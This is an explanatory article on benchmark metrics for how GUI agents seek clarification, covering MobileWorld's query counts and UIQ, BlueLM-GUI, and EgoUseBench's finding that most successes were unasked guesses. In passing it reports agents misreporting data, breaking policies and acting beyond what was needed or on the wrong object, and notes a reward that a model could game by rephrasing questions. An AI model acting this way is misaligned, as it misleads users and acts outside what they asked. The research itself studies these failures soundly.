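# How to measure clarification-seeking in GUI agents: query counts and useful-question metrics

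## When a GUI agent should ask, and what a benchmark can observe

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a phone, browser or desktop computer for a person through its graphical user interface. It reads the screen, taps, clicks or types, looks at the result, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) tested agents on 108 desktop workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, although the same model reached 83.5% on the short tasks of an earlier version of the benchmark. Agents dropped constraints, skipped checks, and guessed at things they could have asked the user, but they seldom had trouble clicking in the right place.

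*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone agents, includes the request "Send an email to Kevin with the message 'Hello'". The phone has a mail app and a contacts app, but Kevin's address is in neither. The address is a missing fact, meaning a detail that the task requires but the instruction leaves out. An agent can invent an address, stop, or ask. To make asking possible, designers add an ask action, often named ask_user, to the agent's list of taps and swipes. This action sends a line of text to the user, and the agent receives the reply along with the next screenshot.

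During a test, the user is normally a language model too, called a simulated user. For the Kevin task, it is given the full goal and the address, kevin_zhang@example.com. It is told to answer only from that information, politely decline unrelated questions, and make nothing up. An interaction task is one designed so that the agent must get at least one missing fact from the user.

When a run ends, the benchmark has a log of every message, reply and tap, and the final state of the device. The log doesn't show whether a question was worth asking, so the benchmark's designers have to judge this themselves, usually by deciding in advance which facts the agent could not have found alone. Much of the difference between metrics comes from how designers make that judgement.

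### Four outcomes and their costs

A task either needs the user's help or does not, and the agent either asks or does not.

| | The agent asks | The agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin's address is nowhere on the phone | Correct question: it can now send the email | Missed question: it guesses or gives up |
| Kevin's address is in Contacts | Unnecessary question: it interrupts the user for something it could look up | Correct silence: it finds the address and sends the email |

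Failing to ask a necessary question is dangerous because the agent keeps acting. In *PersonaCUABench*, a benchmark that words the same web tasks as different users would, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) note that an agent that misreads a request can spend money, send an email, or disclose more than the user intended. The damage can also be hard to see. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a user wanted the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown". The agent entered Shanghai as the starting point and returned a plausible but wrong distance.

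Unnecessary questions also do harm, though more slowly. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of long workflows with details removed, lists interruption, delay while the work waits for a reply, and loss of trust after too many questions. A question can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Li and colleagues forced an agent running GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On 36 action tasks with complete instructions, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from pass to fail, and in each of them the simulated user had answered with a constraint that the instruction did not contain, such as a year that did not match the site's data. The sample is small and the simulated user is partly at fault, but real people also think of new wishes when asked.

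Failing to ask and asking needlessly rarely do equal harm, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. *CLARA* (2026), which concerns plain-language queries to cancer-genomics data, compares its system with a machine-learning classifier. The classifier was much more accurate overall, but it failed to ask about one query whose result depended on the answer. The CLARA system missed no such query but interrupted 13 that needed no clarification. A researcher exploring data might well prefer CLARA, while someone clearing hundreds of routine queries might learn to ignore its questions. On one of its test sets, *When and What to Ask* (2026) separately reports how often a model asks on vague tasks and how often it proceeds directly on clear ones.

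Outside a benchmark, the need to ask is often a matter of degree, though the table shows it as yes or no. Suppose Contacts lists two Kevins and the agent is 90% sure that the user means the colleague. Let a correctly addressed email be worth 1 and a misdirected one 0. Sending at once is worth 0.9 on average, while asking is worth 1 minus a penalty for interrupting the user. If the penalty is 0.05, the agent should ask (0.95 against 0.9). If it is 0.2, the agent should send (0.9 against 0.8). *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on this comparison. It simulates possible answers, estimates how well it could act on them, subtracts a penalty for the question and reply, and asks only if the result is better than acting now. The paper reports that asking first often brings no benefit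 when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, which is hard to do with a misdirected email.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on timing. On its first screen, the agent cannot know whether Contacts holds the address, so a question that is premature at step one may be correct at step five. *VeriOS* (2025) describes a GUI agent that decides at every screenshot whether to ask. It must ask when it classes the situation as untrustworthy and must not ask when it classes the situation as normal. Most benchmarks judge the task as a whole, so they give the same credit to an agent that asks before looking as to one that looks first.

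### Relevant, informative and decisive questions

People may call a question useful because it is relevant, informative, or decisive. A question is relevant if it targets a missing fact, informative if its answer gives the agent a missing fact it did not yet have, and decisive if the task would have failed without its answer.

If Kevin's address is nowhere on the phone, the question "What is Kevin's email address?" is relevant, informative and decisive. If the agent receives the address and then asks, "So it is kevin_zhang@example.com?", the second question is still relevant because it concerns the missing fact, but the agent learns nothing from the answer and would have sent the email anyway. When the address is in Contacts, the original question is relevant and its answer is informative, at least to an agent that has not looked there, but the question is not decisive because the agent could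 have found the address in a few taps.

Li and colleagues examined the 609 questions that agents built on nine models asked in their main experiment. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Agents that asked about an omitted requirement did not always go on to meet it. They did so in 10 of 33 cases on information-gathering tasks and in 14 of 20 on tasks that change a site.

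Some clarifying questions fail because the simulated user has no answer to give. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, allows one clarifying question on each of 518 underspecified queries. Its simulated user answers "unknown" when the hidden intent does not specify what the system asked about, which happened 60% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the failed questions were natural ones to ask, such as questions about a city or province, which consistently yielded little information.

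Relevance is the easiest of the three to score, since a judge needs only the question and the list of missing facts. To score informativeness, the judge must also read the reply and keep track of what the agent already knew. Decisiveness is harder to score because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had not asked. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (2021), a paper on voice assistants, approximates this by treating a question as unnecessary if the user picks the option the system would have chosen anyway. This method requires a ranked list of guesses, which a GUI agent lacks when it has no idea of Kevin's address.

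*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) computes two scores over the checkpoints at which an agent asked something. The first is the share at which it asked the right question, and the second is the share at which it also went on to pass the checkpoint. The gap between them shows how often agents get a useful answer but still fail. Passing a checkpoint after a question does not prove that the agent needed to ask, so the second score is weaker evidence than it looks. Stronger evidence requires a rerun without the answer, or a task that cannot be passed without it.

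A question can reduce uncertainty without helping the agent complete the task. "What is Kevin's surname?" narrows down who Kevin is but leaves the address field empty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to choosing questions by expected information gain, a standard measure of how much an answer should reduce uncertainty, because it can favour questions that make no difference to the task.

### Messages and information requests

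Counting questions requires a definition of a single question. In another example from Kong and colleagues, a user wants to remove a few events from a busy day. The agent lists four calendar entries, asks which to delete, and asks whether to delete one occurrence or the whole series if any of them repeat. This is one message and one ask action, but it contains two information requests because the user has two separate things to decide.

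The query count is the number of ask actions, so it is 1 here. It would also be 1 for a message with ten requests, but 2 if the agent had put these two requests in separate messages. A metric that penalises messages therefore gives agents a reason to bundle requests, which another benchmark can count as a fault. When Pu and colleagues had a language model label the faults in agents' questions, the most common category was poor question quality, mainly because of compound questions.

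*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised phone agents, counts information requests instead. A language-model judge splits each message into the separate things the user must decide or supply. "Should I use Kevin's work address or his private one?" is one request, since both options answer the same question. If the agent asks it again later, the judge counts it again. This count is closer to the effort a user makes, but it relies on the model's judgement and is no longer mechanical.

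The simulated user also affects the query count. In *iPrefBench*, it is instructed to answer only what the agent asks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should clarify, the simulated user replies to an ask action with the details that the designers removed from the task, so an agent could ask a vague question and receive all of them. A query count of 1 is much less informative about the agent's skill in that setting than in one where the agent must request each fact separately.

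### Success rate, precision, recall and F1

Success rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted. The other common measures, recall and precision, come from information retrieval. Applied to questions, recall is the share of missing facts that the agent obtained by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were needed.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks that are missing five facts in total. It makes four information requests. Three each return a different missing fact, and the fourth is for a phone number that was already in Contacts. The agent passes two tasks.

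- Success rate = 2/4 = 50%
- Recall = 3/5 = 60%
- Precision = 3/4 = 75%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. An agent that obtains every missing fact by asking about everything might have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.53, while F1 is about 0.10. F1 also gives a missed fact and an unnecessary request equal weight, which is a strong assumption because the two can cause very different harm.

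Repeated requests change precision. If the agent asks for one of its three facts a second time, it has made five requests. *iPrefBench* credits only requests for new facts, so precision falls to 3/5, or 60%. A benchmark that accepts any request on a relevant subject would report 4/5, or 80%. *When and What to Ask* uses a coarser measure, the share of dialogues with at least one unnecessary question after the model has everything it needs. A dialogue with one such question therefore counts the same as a dialogue with ten. Precision is undefined for an agent that never asks, because the formula divides by zero.

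Two benchmarks can also report F1 for different things. *CLAIM* (2026), which tests language models on user queries, computes F1 over yes-or-no decisions about whether a query needs clarification. A model could score perfectly on these decisions and still always ask unhelpful questions, so *CLAIM* scores the content of the question separately.

### How designers make a missing fact

Benchmark designers usually start from a complete task. For the email example, Kong and colleagues had annotators write an achievable instruction with the full address in it, then replace the address with "Kevin". The annotators checked that the address could not be found on the device, for instance in Contacts. The simulated user received the address. The mail app records the recipient, subject and body of every email it sends, and a program compares them with the expected values to grade the task. The team also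 ran the interaction tasks with the ask action disabled, and every model they tried scored 0%, which is good evidence that those tasks cannot be passed without the user.

That test is worth running because a task does not always depend on the detail removed from it. Pu and colleagues generated 233 incomplete versions of 13 office tasks and had agents attempt each one several times without help. In 146 versions the agents always failed ("outcome-critical"), in 54 the results varied between attempts ("divergent"), and in 15 the agents reliably worked out the missing detail ("benign"). So in 69 of the 233, about 30%, an agent succeeded at least once without the information. The remaining 18 had become different but valid tasks, much as "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users" when the age range is removed. Some of the "outcome-critical" failures probably had nothing to do with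 the missing detail, because the models passed only 54% to 69% of the original tasks even with full instructions and three attempts.

How the designers remove the detail also affects how hard the task is. Pu and colleagues compared deleting the detail to replacing it with something vague, such as "the file". The vague version could be harder, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a missing detail might have prompted a question. "Kevin" is a vague replacement of this kind.

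In other benchmarks, the gap arises less artificially. In *OSWorld 2.0*, it can come from conflicting records that the agent finds partway through a job, such as an inconsistency in an expense claim. Li and colleagues have a language model restate a complete task in the words of a particular person, who may leave things out or add new conditions. The requests sound more like real ones, but the designers lose control over what is missing. The simulated user added details that were absent from the original task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%.

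An agent can sometimes guess even a well-hidden fact. It is unlikely to guess Kevin's address, but a restaurant app's default table for two will often match the size of the party. Ning and colleagues therefore choose missing values that differ from the app's defaults where they can. When a guess or a default does pass, the result is a lucky success, and the phone ends in the same state as if the agent had asked.

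## BlueLM-GUI and EgoUseBench: scoring only the finished task

The simplest way to handle an agent's questions is not to score them. If a task requires a missing fact, an agent that does not ask should fail, so the success rate already reflects whether it asked. Designers then need no rule to separate good questions from bad ones. This reasoning holds for Kevin's address, which an agent could almost never guess. It is weaker when the user could mean only two or three things, because an agent that picks one will often be right.

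### BlueLM-GUI's single metric

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker vivo, argues for a single success rate. It describes a phone agent, BlueLM-GUI, and a benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench, with 150 requests across 40 apps on real phones. In close to 40% of the requests, the agent should stop to consult the user.

The agent has two actions for involving the user. With clarify, it asks for information missing from the instruction, such as which of several readings the user meant, and continues after the answer. With call_user, it hands back control before a consequential step that it should not decide on for the user, such as a payment or a deletion.

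The success rate gives no partial credit, because Ye and colleagues think a mostly finished task is worth nothing to a phone's owner. An agent loses no points for stopping to consult the user, and on some requests it must do so to pass. If it goes past a decision about money or private data without using call_user, it fails, even if it appears to have completed the task. On requests the agent should refuse, a correct refusal or clarification counts as a success. The team concludes that a model cannot raise its score by acting recklessly.

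This success rate therefore covers more than the final state of the phone. Several vision-language models, each with its own rules, judge whether the agent reached the goal and whether it consulted the user at the right moments. A run passes only if they all agree, and human experts settle split cases. The claim about recklessness also depends on the mix of requests. A companion benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench-Basic, contains no requests that the agent should refuse, and the team acknowledges that a reckless model could do well on it.

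BlueLM-GUI scored 87.4% on MobileGUI-VBench. The next best model, ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro, scored 82.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%. Qwen3.8-Max scored 85.3% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks in an emulator, but only 64.2% on MobileGUI-VBench. Ye and colleagues take such drops as a sign that being good at carrying out tasks does not make a model good at consulting the user. The drops may also reflect MobileGUI-VBench's many tasks in which one step depends on the result of another. BlueLM-GUI's developers also built the benchmark.

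A single number cannot separate these explanations. Suppose exactly 40% of the requests need a consultation. BlueLM-GUI failed 12.6% of all requests, so even if every failure was on a request that needed a consultation, it passed at least two-thirds of those requests. A score of 56.9% is much less informative, because an agent could get it by handling every consultation correctly and passing 28% of the other requests, or by never consulting anyone and passing 95% of the others. The first agent needs to get better at operating apps, and the second needs to learn to ask.

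The judges can also fail an agent for interrupting at the wrong moment, but again the published score does not show how often they did. The effect of needless questions is easier to see in BlueLM-GUI's training reward. Half of a run's reward depends on how far the agent got, and the other half is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps. With four necessary sub-goals, a run of eight steps earns 4/8 on that second half, and one needless question lowers this to 4/9.

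### EgoUseBench's Clarify tasks

BlueLM-GUI's judges look at how the agent behaved during the task. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) score only the result the agent leaves on a website, and they later examined how the agent produced it.

In EgoUseBench, the agent assists a hypothetical user wearing smart glasses. It receives the user's words, video frames from the user's viewpoint and a view of the browser, and works on local imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 172 of the 200 main tasks, the request or the scene changes during the run. The other 28 are Clarify tasks, in which the opening scene contains several things the user might mean. Twelve of these depend on an object's position, eleven on the order of events, and five on a visible attribute such as colour or size.

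The agent can ask questions through ask_user. On a Clarify task, its first question gets a reply the designers wrote in advance, whatever the question was. The reply identifies the right object without naming a product on the site. Any further question gets "I've already answered". The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent asks. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't test how well the agent words the question. Each question uses one of the 20 allowed steps. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, took about ten steps per task on average, so it usually had room for a question.

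At the end of a run, a program compares the shopping cart, playlist or saved places with a list of acceptable results. The items and quantities must be right, with nothing extra. Corrected mistakes don't affect the grade, and neither does whether the agent asked the user questions. The advantages are that the agent can take any route to the goal and the grade doesn't depend on a language model's assessment of the run.

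One task shows the drawback. The user asks for the candy directly next to a blue bag of Airheads, but there is Trolli candy to its left and Russell Stover candy to its right. Terra asked which one the user meant, learned that it was the one on the left, and added Trolli to the cart. Three other models added Trolli without asking, and all four passed.

### The review of 78 successes

Chen and colleagues ran four models on the 28 Clarify tasks, which made 112 runs, and reviewed all 78 that succeeded. For each one, they read what the agent had seen and been told up to the step at which it selected the item it kept. They then gave the run one of four labels:

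- Reply: the agent had received an answer that settled what the user meant.
- Evidence: the agent had not asked, but what it had seen settled the matter, or the same item suited every plausible reading.
- Unresolved: at least two plausible readings were still open, and they called for different choices on the website.
- Unclear: the reviewers could not tell whether the available cues settled the matter.

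| Model | Successes in 28 runs | Reply | Evidence | Unresolved | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 23 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 20 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 3 | 3 | 69 | 3 |

In 69 of the 78 successes (88%), the agent made its choice while the request was still ambiguous. These lucky successes received full credit, and the review did not change the scores. Terra asked a question in only one of the 28 tasks, so its 82% success rate on them does not show that it is good at clarifying requests.

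The team did not label the successes of two weaker models, Kimi K2.6 (11 successes) and Qwen3.5-27b (16 successes). Neither model asked anything in these runs, so only three of the 105 successes across all six models followed a reply.

All these runs were in the online setting, where the video arrives in portions while the agent works. In the offline setting, the agent has the whole recording before it starts. This made almost no difference to how often the models asked:

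| Model | Runs with a question, offline | Runs with a question, online | Successes, offline | Successes, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2 | 1 | 20 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27b | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 |

Each figure is out of 28. The models asked questions in four of 168 offline runs and three of 168 online runs, always before selecting anything. Six of those seven runs succeeded, but seven runs are too few to show how much asking helps. Success counts changed far more between settings than question counts did. DeepSeek had five fewer successes online than offline and Qwen had five more, though neither asked a question in either setting. Someone who saw only the success rates might have attributed Qwen's gain to better clarification.

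Agents tested elsewhere are also reluctant to ask. On the information-gathering tasks of Li and colleagues, only two of nine models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs. On tasks that change a site, agents asked questions, mostly to confirm, in 78% of runs when the user had requested a review first. When the user had told them to act, they asked in 16%. Agents seem to ask mainly when the user has invited it.

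The rate also varies for a given model. Chen and colleagues built longer tasks that combine an ambiguous request with later changes, and allowed 30 steps for each. Gemini obtained a reply in 26 of 68 such tasks, compared with one of the 28 earlier tasks. It passed 53 of the 68, so at least 27 of its successes came without a reply. The reason for the extra questions is unclear because both the tasks and the step limit had changed.

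### Why so many guesses pass

An agent that guesses between two equally likely readings will be right about half the time. Terra did better, with 20 Unresolved successes and five failures. None of the failures followed a reply, so they could all have been wrong guesses. Even then, Terra guessed right in 20 of 25 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well in about one of every 500 sets of 25 cases.

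"Unresolved" therefore describes what the agent could have known and doesn't show that it chose at random. The scenes may contain weak cues that make one reading more likely without ruling out the other. Models may also share a habit, such as choosing the most prominent object, that happens to match the designers' intent. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a phone-agent benchmark, agents filled in some missing requirements from general knowledge. A person might make the same choices as Terra and think them reasonable.

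The task construction also leaves room for guessing. Chen and colleagues checked whether an agent could solve a task without the information it was meant to need. They count it as a shortcut if one result satisfies every remaining interpretation of the task, but explicitly exclude lucky guesses. This rule is sensible for checking that a task is ambiguous, but it allows tasks with only two candidates.

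A fair defence of the success rate is that luck averages out. If each of the 28 tasks has two readings, a pure guesser would pass about 14 and an agent that always asked could pass all 28, so the better policy would still score higher. In practice the margin is much smaller. Terra passed all 28 tasks when the team gave it the full request in words instead of a video, and 23 when it had the video and asked hardly any questions. Asking could have gained it at most about five tasks, and some of those failures may have had other causes. A developer who trains for success alone would have little reason to teach Terra to ask.

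It is hard to say how far the 88% carries over to other benchmarks. The 78 successes come from only 28 tasks, so a single guessable task can add up to four successes; the candy task added three. Each model attempted each task once. Reviewers assigned the labels afterwards, using the designers' reply to check which object the user meant, and the paper does not report how well they agreed on the labels. Careful people can disagree about whether two readings are both plausible. However, two people who checked a sample for task quality both accepted seven of its eight Clarify tasks, so the ambiguity is probably real in most of them. The team labelled only successes, so the review does not show what share of guesses fail.

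### Making lucky successes rarer or easier to see

A designer can make guesses less likely to pass by adding more plausible candidates, or by choosing intended values that differ from an app's defaults, as Ning and colleagues do. It also helps to record which wrong candidate the agent chose. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told coding agents, for example, to delete "the old one" where several objects fit the description. A program compares the system before and after, and reports separately whether the agent did the intended thing, touched the wrong object, or did more than it needed to. Across instructions of varying clarity, agents that acted touched the wrong object or did more than needed in 56% to 68% of runs. This method distinguishes bad guesses from other errors, which a pass/fail score does not, but an agent that guesses correctly still passes.

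Repeating each task catches some lucky guesses. An agent that picks at random between two candidates has a one-in-eight chance of passing three times in a row. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran command-line tasks with unclear or missing information three times each, and did not answer the agents' questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at least once on 39.9% of the tasks but all three times on only 11.0%. GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once on fewer tasks (36.1%) but all three times on more (12.3%). Guessing is only one reason results vary between runs, and repetition doesn't catch an agent that makes the same guess every time. A model that always chooses the candy on the left will pass the Trolli task on every attempt.

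For that agent, the designer could write two versions of the task with the same scene and request, but have the user mean the candy on the left in one and the candy on the right in the other. An agent that always chooses left passes only one version. A random guesser passes both a quarter of the time, and an agent that asks can pass both every time. EgoUseBench would need little more than a second reply and a second list of acceptable carts. Counting a success only when the agent passes both versions would reward asking much more strongly than the present score does.

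The benchmark AppWorld-UL is stricter and counts a success only if the agent asked. Without exceptions, this rule would remove the 69 lucky successes among the 78 in EgoUseBench, but also the three labelled Evidence, in which the agent did not need to ask. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried a broader version on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. They cancelled any success in which the agent had broken a policy, misreported data, ignored the user's stated wishes or committed a similar fault. Between 27% and 78% of successes had such a fault, depending on the model and the type of task, and the ranking of the models changed. A language model did most of this checking, so its errors may account for part of the drop in successes. Designers avoid this kind of judgement by checking only the final state.

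A guess is also better when the agent tells the user about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts responses to vague requests into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the problem. EgoUseBench could make the same distinction, since an agent can add a message when it finishes. If the agent buys the Trolli and mentions that it took "next to" to mean on the left, the user can correct the order before it ships. Currently, it gets the same score as an agent that buys the Trolli without comment.

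## MobileWorld: counting queries and dividing success by them

A success rate doesn't account for the agent's questions. The simplest way to include them in the score is to count them, which a program can do without reading them. MobileWorld, the phone benchmark that includes the Kevin task, counts questions and also divides each success by the number of questions the agent asked during the task.

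### The tasks and the simulated user

MobileWorld has 201 tasks across 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. In the 116 "GUI-only" tasks, the instruction is complete and the agent works only through the screen. Another 45 are interaction tasks. In the remaining 40, the agent can also call outside tools, such as one that reads a GitHub repository, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. The tasks are long, and GPT-5 took 27.8 steps on average, with a limit of 50. Programs, not language models, grade every run by inspecting databases, files, app logs or the agent's text answer.

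GPT-4.1 plays the user and, as in the Kevin task, must refuse unrelated questions. Kong and colleagues set its temperature to 0 so that its replies vary as little as possible between runs. They acknowledge that it does not reproduce real users' impatience, ambiguous answers or unexpected follow-ups.

The prompt doesn't tell the simulated user to reveal only the fact the agent asked for, so a vague question might get all the information in one reply.

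Three of the tested agents split the work between two models. A general model (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro) looked at the screen and described the next action in words, such as tapping the Send button. A smaller model, UI-Ins-7B, then found the right spot on the screen. The general model was instructed to use ask_user if it lacked the information to complete the task, with no mention of any downside to asking. Other agents, such as ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, used one model for both jobs.

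### Average User Queries and UIQ

Average User Queries is the number of ask actions the agent took on the 45 interaction tasks, divided by 45. It includes repeated questions and questions on tasks the agent failed, but not questions on the other 156 tasks.

The second measure is User Interaction Quality, or UIQ. Each interaction task gets a score q:

- If the agent passes after c ask actions, with c at least 1, then q = 1/c.
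- If the agent fails, or never asks, then q = 0.

Let T be the number of non-interaction tasks on which the agent asked at least one question. Then:

- UIQ = (sum of q over the interaction tasks) / (45 + T)

Suppose a benchmark has four interaction tasks and six others. An agent passes one interaction task after one query (q = 1), passes another after two (q = 0.5), passes a third without asking (q = 0), and asks once on the fourth but fails it (q = 0). It also queries the user on two of the other tasks. Its interaction success is 3/4, or 75%, its Average User Queries is 4/4, or 1.0, and its UIQ is 1.5/(4 + 2), or 0.25.

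UIQ improves on the plain success rate by giving no credit to an agent that passes without asking. The 69 lucky successes in EgoUseBench would have scored zero. But UIQ counts messages regardless of their content, so an agent that opens with "Shall I begin?", learns nothing from the reply and then guesses correctly gets the full point.

### The December 2025 results

Kong and colleagues published the first measurements in December 2025. All the models in them are now old.

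| Model | Success, GUI-only tasks | Success, interaction tasks | Average User Queries | UIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 26.3% | 32.4% | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 16.1% | 6.7% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 12.8% | 4.4% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
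| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.9% | 6.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The query count is most informative when it is low. Gemini averaged 0.36 queries per task, or 16 queries over 45 tasks, so it asked nothing on at least 29. It passed GUI-only tasks about as often as GPT-5 did, so operating the phone was probably not its problem. Kong and colleagues conclude that Gemini asks too little, and the count supports this. Claude averaged 0.76 queries per task, or 34 in total, so it asked nothing on at least 11 tasks.

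An average above 1 sets no such limit. GPT-5's 50 queries could be one question on each of 44 tasks and six on the last, or 25 on each of two tasks. A higher or lower count also isn't better in itself. Doubao asked slightly more questions than GPT-5 but passed about half as many interaction tasks.

Gemini scored higher than Doubao on UIQ, although Doubao passed more interaction tasks. Compared with its results on GUI-only tasks, Doubao also did better on interaction tasks, while Gemini did much worse on them. This suggests that limited skill with apps held Doubao back more than reluctance to ask did, though the two sets of tasks may not be equally hard.

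The differences are also uncertain because there are only 45 tasks. GPT-5 passed 28 of them, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 48% to 75%, and Claude and Gemini are six tasks apart.

### Later scores

The official leaderboard, maintained by Kong and colleagues, reports neither query counts nor UIQ. In May 2026, its score columns showed success overall and on GUI-only, interaction and MCP tasks, which by then numbered 117, 44 and 40 respectively. Readers can also compare recorded runs side by side, so they could still count the questions by hand.

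Most of the newer published scores are for the GUI-only tasks, which require nothing from the user. In July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, gave these results on the 117 GUI-only tasks:

| Model | Success, GUI-only tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | 82.1% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% |

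Other researchers have made the same choice. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that control phones by typed commands, names Seed-1.8 as the strongest agent on the leaderboard, with 52.1%. This figure also appears to cover only the GUI-only tasks, since it equals 61 of 117. *From Interaction to Capability* (October 2026) also uses the 117 tasks and excludes the simulated user.

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), from the laboratory that built MobileWorld, gives newer interaction scores. Its largest model passed 51.1% of the interaction tasks, its 32B model 46.7% and its 8B model 22.2%, all below GPT-5's 62.2%. The report gives no query counts or UIQ, so readers can't tell whether the models asked once or five times per success. In reinforcement learning, the team rewarded these models for completing tasks and penalised them for repeating actions. The penalty did not apply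 to actions of the same type with different content, so a model could rephrase a question without losing reward.

Alibaba's newer benchmark, MobileWorld-Real, runs 409 tasks on physical phones, and some of its requests also leave out necessary information. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* also evaluates those runs by success, with no separate score for questions. The published scores show that agents have become much better at operating phones since December 2025, but not whether they have become better at asking for missing information.

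### Why UIQ can never exceed the success rate

Every model's UIQ was at or below its interaction success rate. Kong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents asked questions that raised the query count without helping them succeed. They single out Doubao, whose UIQ was 0.13 against a success rate of 32.4%, as often asking redundant or ineffective questions.

However, the formula guarantees that UIQ will never be higher than the success rate. Let s be 1 if the agent passes an interaction task and 0 if it fails. If the agent asked, then c is at least 1, so q = s/c is at most s. If it did not ask, q is 0, which is also at most s. The sum of q is therefore at most the number of interaction tasks passed. The denominator, 45 + T, is at least 45. So:

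- UIQ ≤ (interaction tasks passed) / 45 = interaction success rate

If an agent passes at least one task, the two values are equal only if it asked exactly once on every interaction task it passed and never asked on any other kind of task. Any other pattern makes them differ, including passing an interaction task without asking. We can therefore infer very little from the existence of a gap, and its size can have several causes.

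GPT-5 passed 28 interaction tasks and made 50 queries on the 45. Each row below reproduces these figures and its UIQ of 0.40.

| Source of the gap | The 28 passed tasks | Queries on the 17 failed tasks | Other tasks with a question | UIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra queries | 8 with one query, 20 with two | 2 | 0 | 18/45 = 0.40 |
| Successes without asking | 18 with one query, 10 with none | 32 | 0 | 18/45 = 0.40 |
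| Questions on other tasks | 28 with one query | 22 | 25 | 28/70 = 0.40 |
| A mixture | 20 with one query, 8 with two | 14 | 15 | 24/60 = 0.40 |

Extra queries alone could explain the whole gap only if GPT-5 asked nothing on at least 15 of the 17 tasks it failed, while asking on every task it passed. Each extra query removes at most half a point, so losing ten points takes at least 20 of them, which leaves two queries for the failed tasks. Ten successes without asking are also unlikely, given that models scored 0% when Kong and colleagues disabled the ask action. It seems quite possible that GPT-5 asked questions on 25 of the 156 other tasks (16%). A mixture of these explanations is probably closest to the truth. Knowing T would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the published tables do not include it.

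These causes imply different things about the agent. Questions on other tasks support Kong and colleagues' reading, since those instructions were complete. A user might still welcome some of these questions, such as a request for confirmation before a deletion. Extra queries on an interaction task may be redundant, or the task may have been missing two facts. Successes without asking are a sign that the agent asks too few questions.

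The figure of 25 is approximate because some printed rates do not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of the stated totals. Weighting GPT-5's three category rates by task count gives an overall success rate of 55.4%, but the paper prints 51.7%. The 2026 conference version by Kong and colleagues repeats these figures in its main tables, but an appendix gives GPT-5 an interaction success rate of 64.4% and mentions 198 evaluated tasks. If the rate is 64.4%, or 29 passes, the number of other tasks with a question would be about 27.

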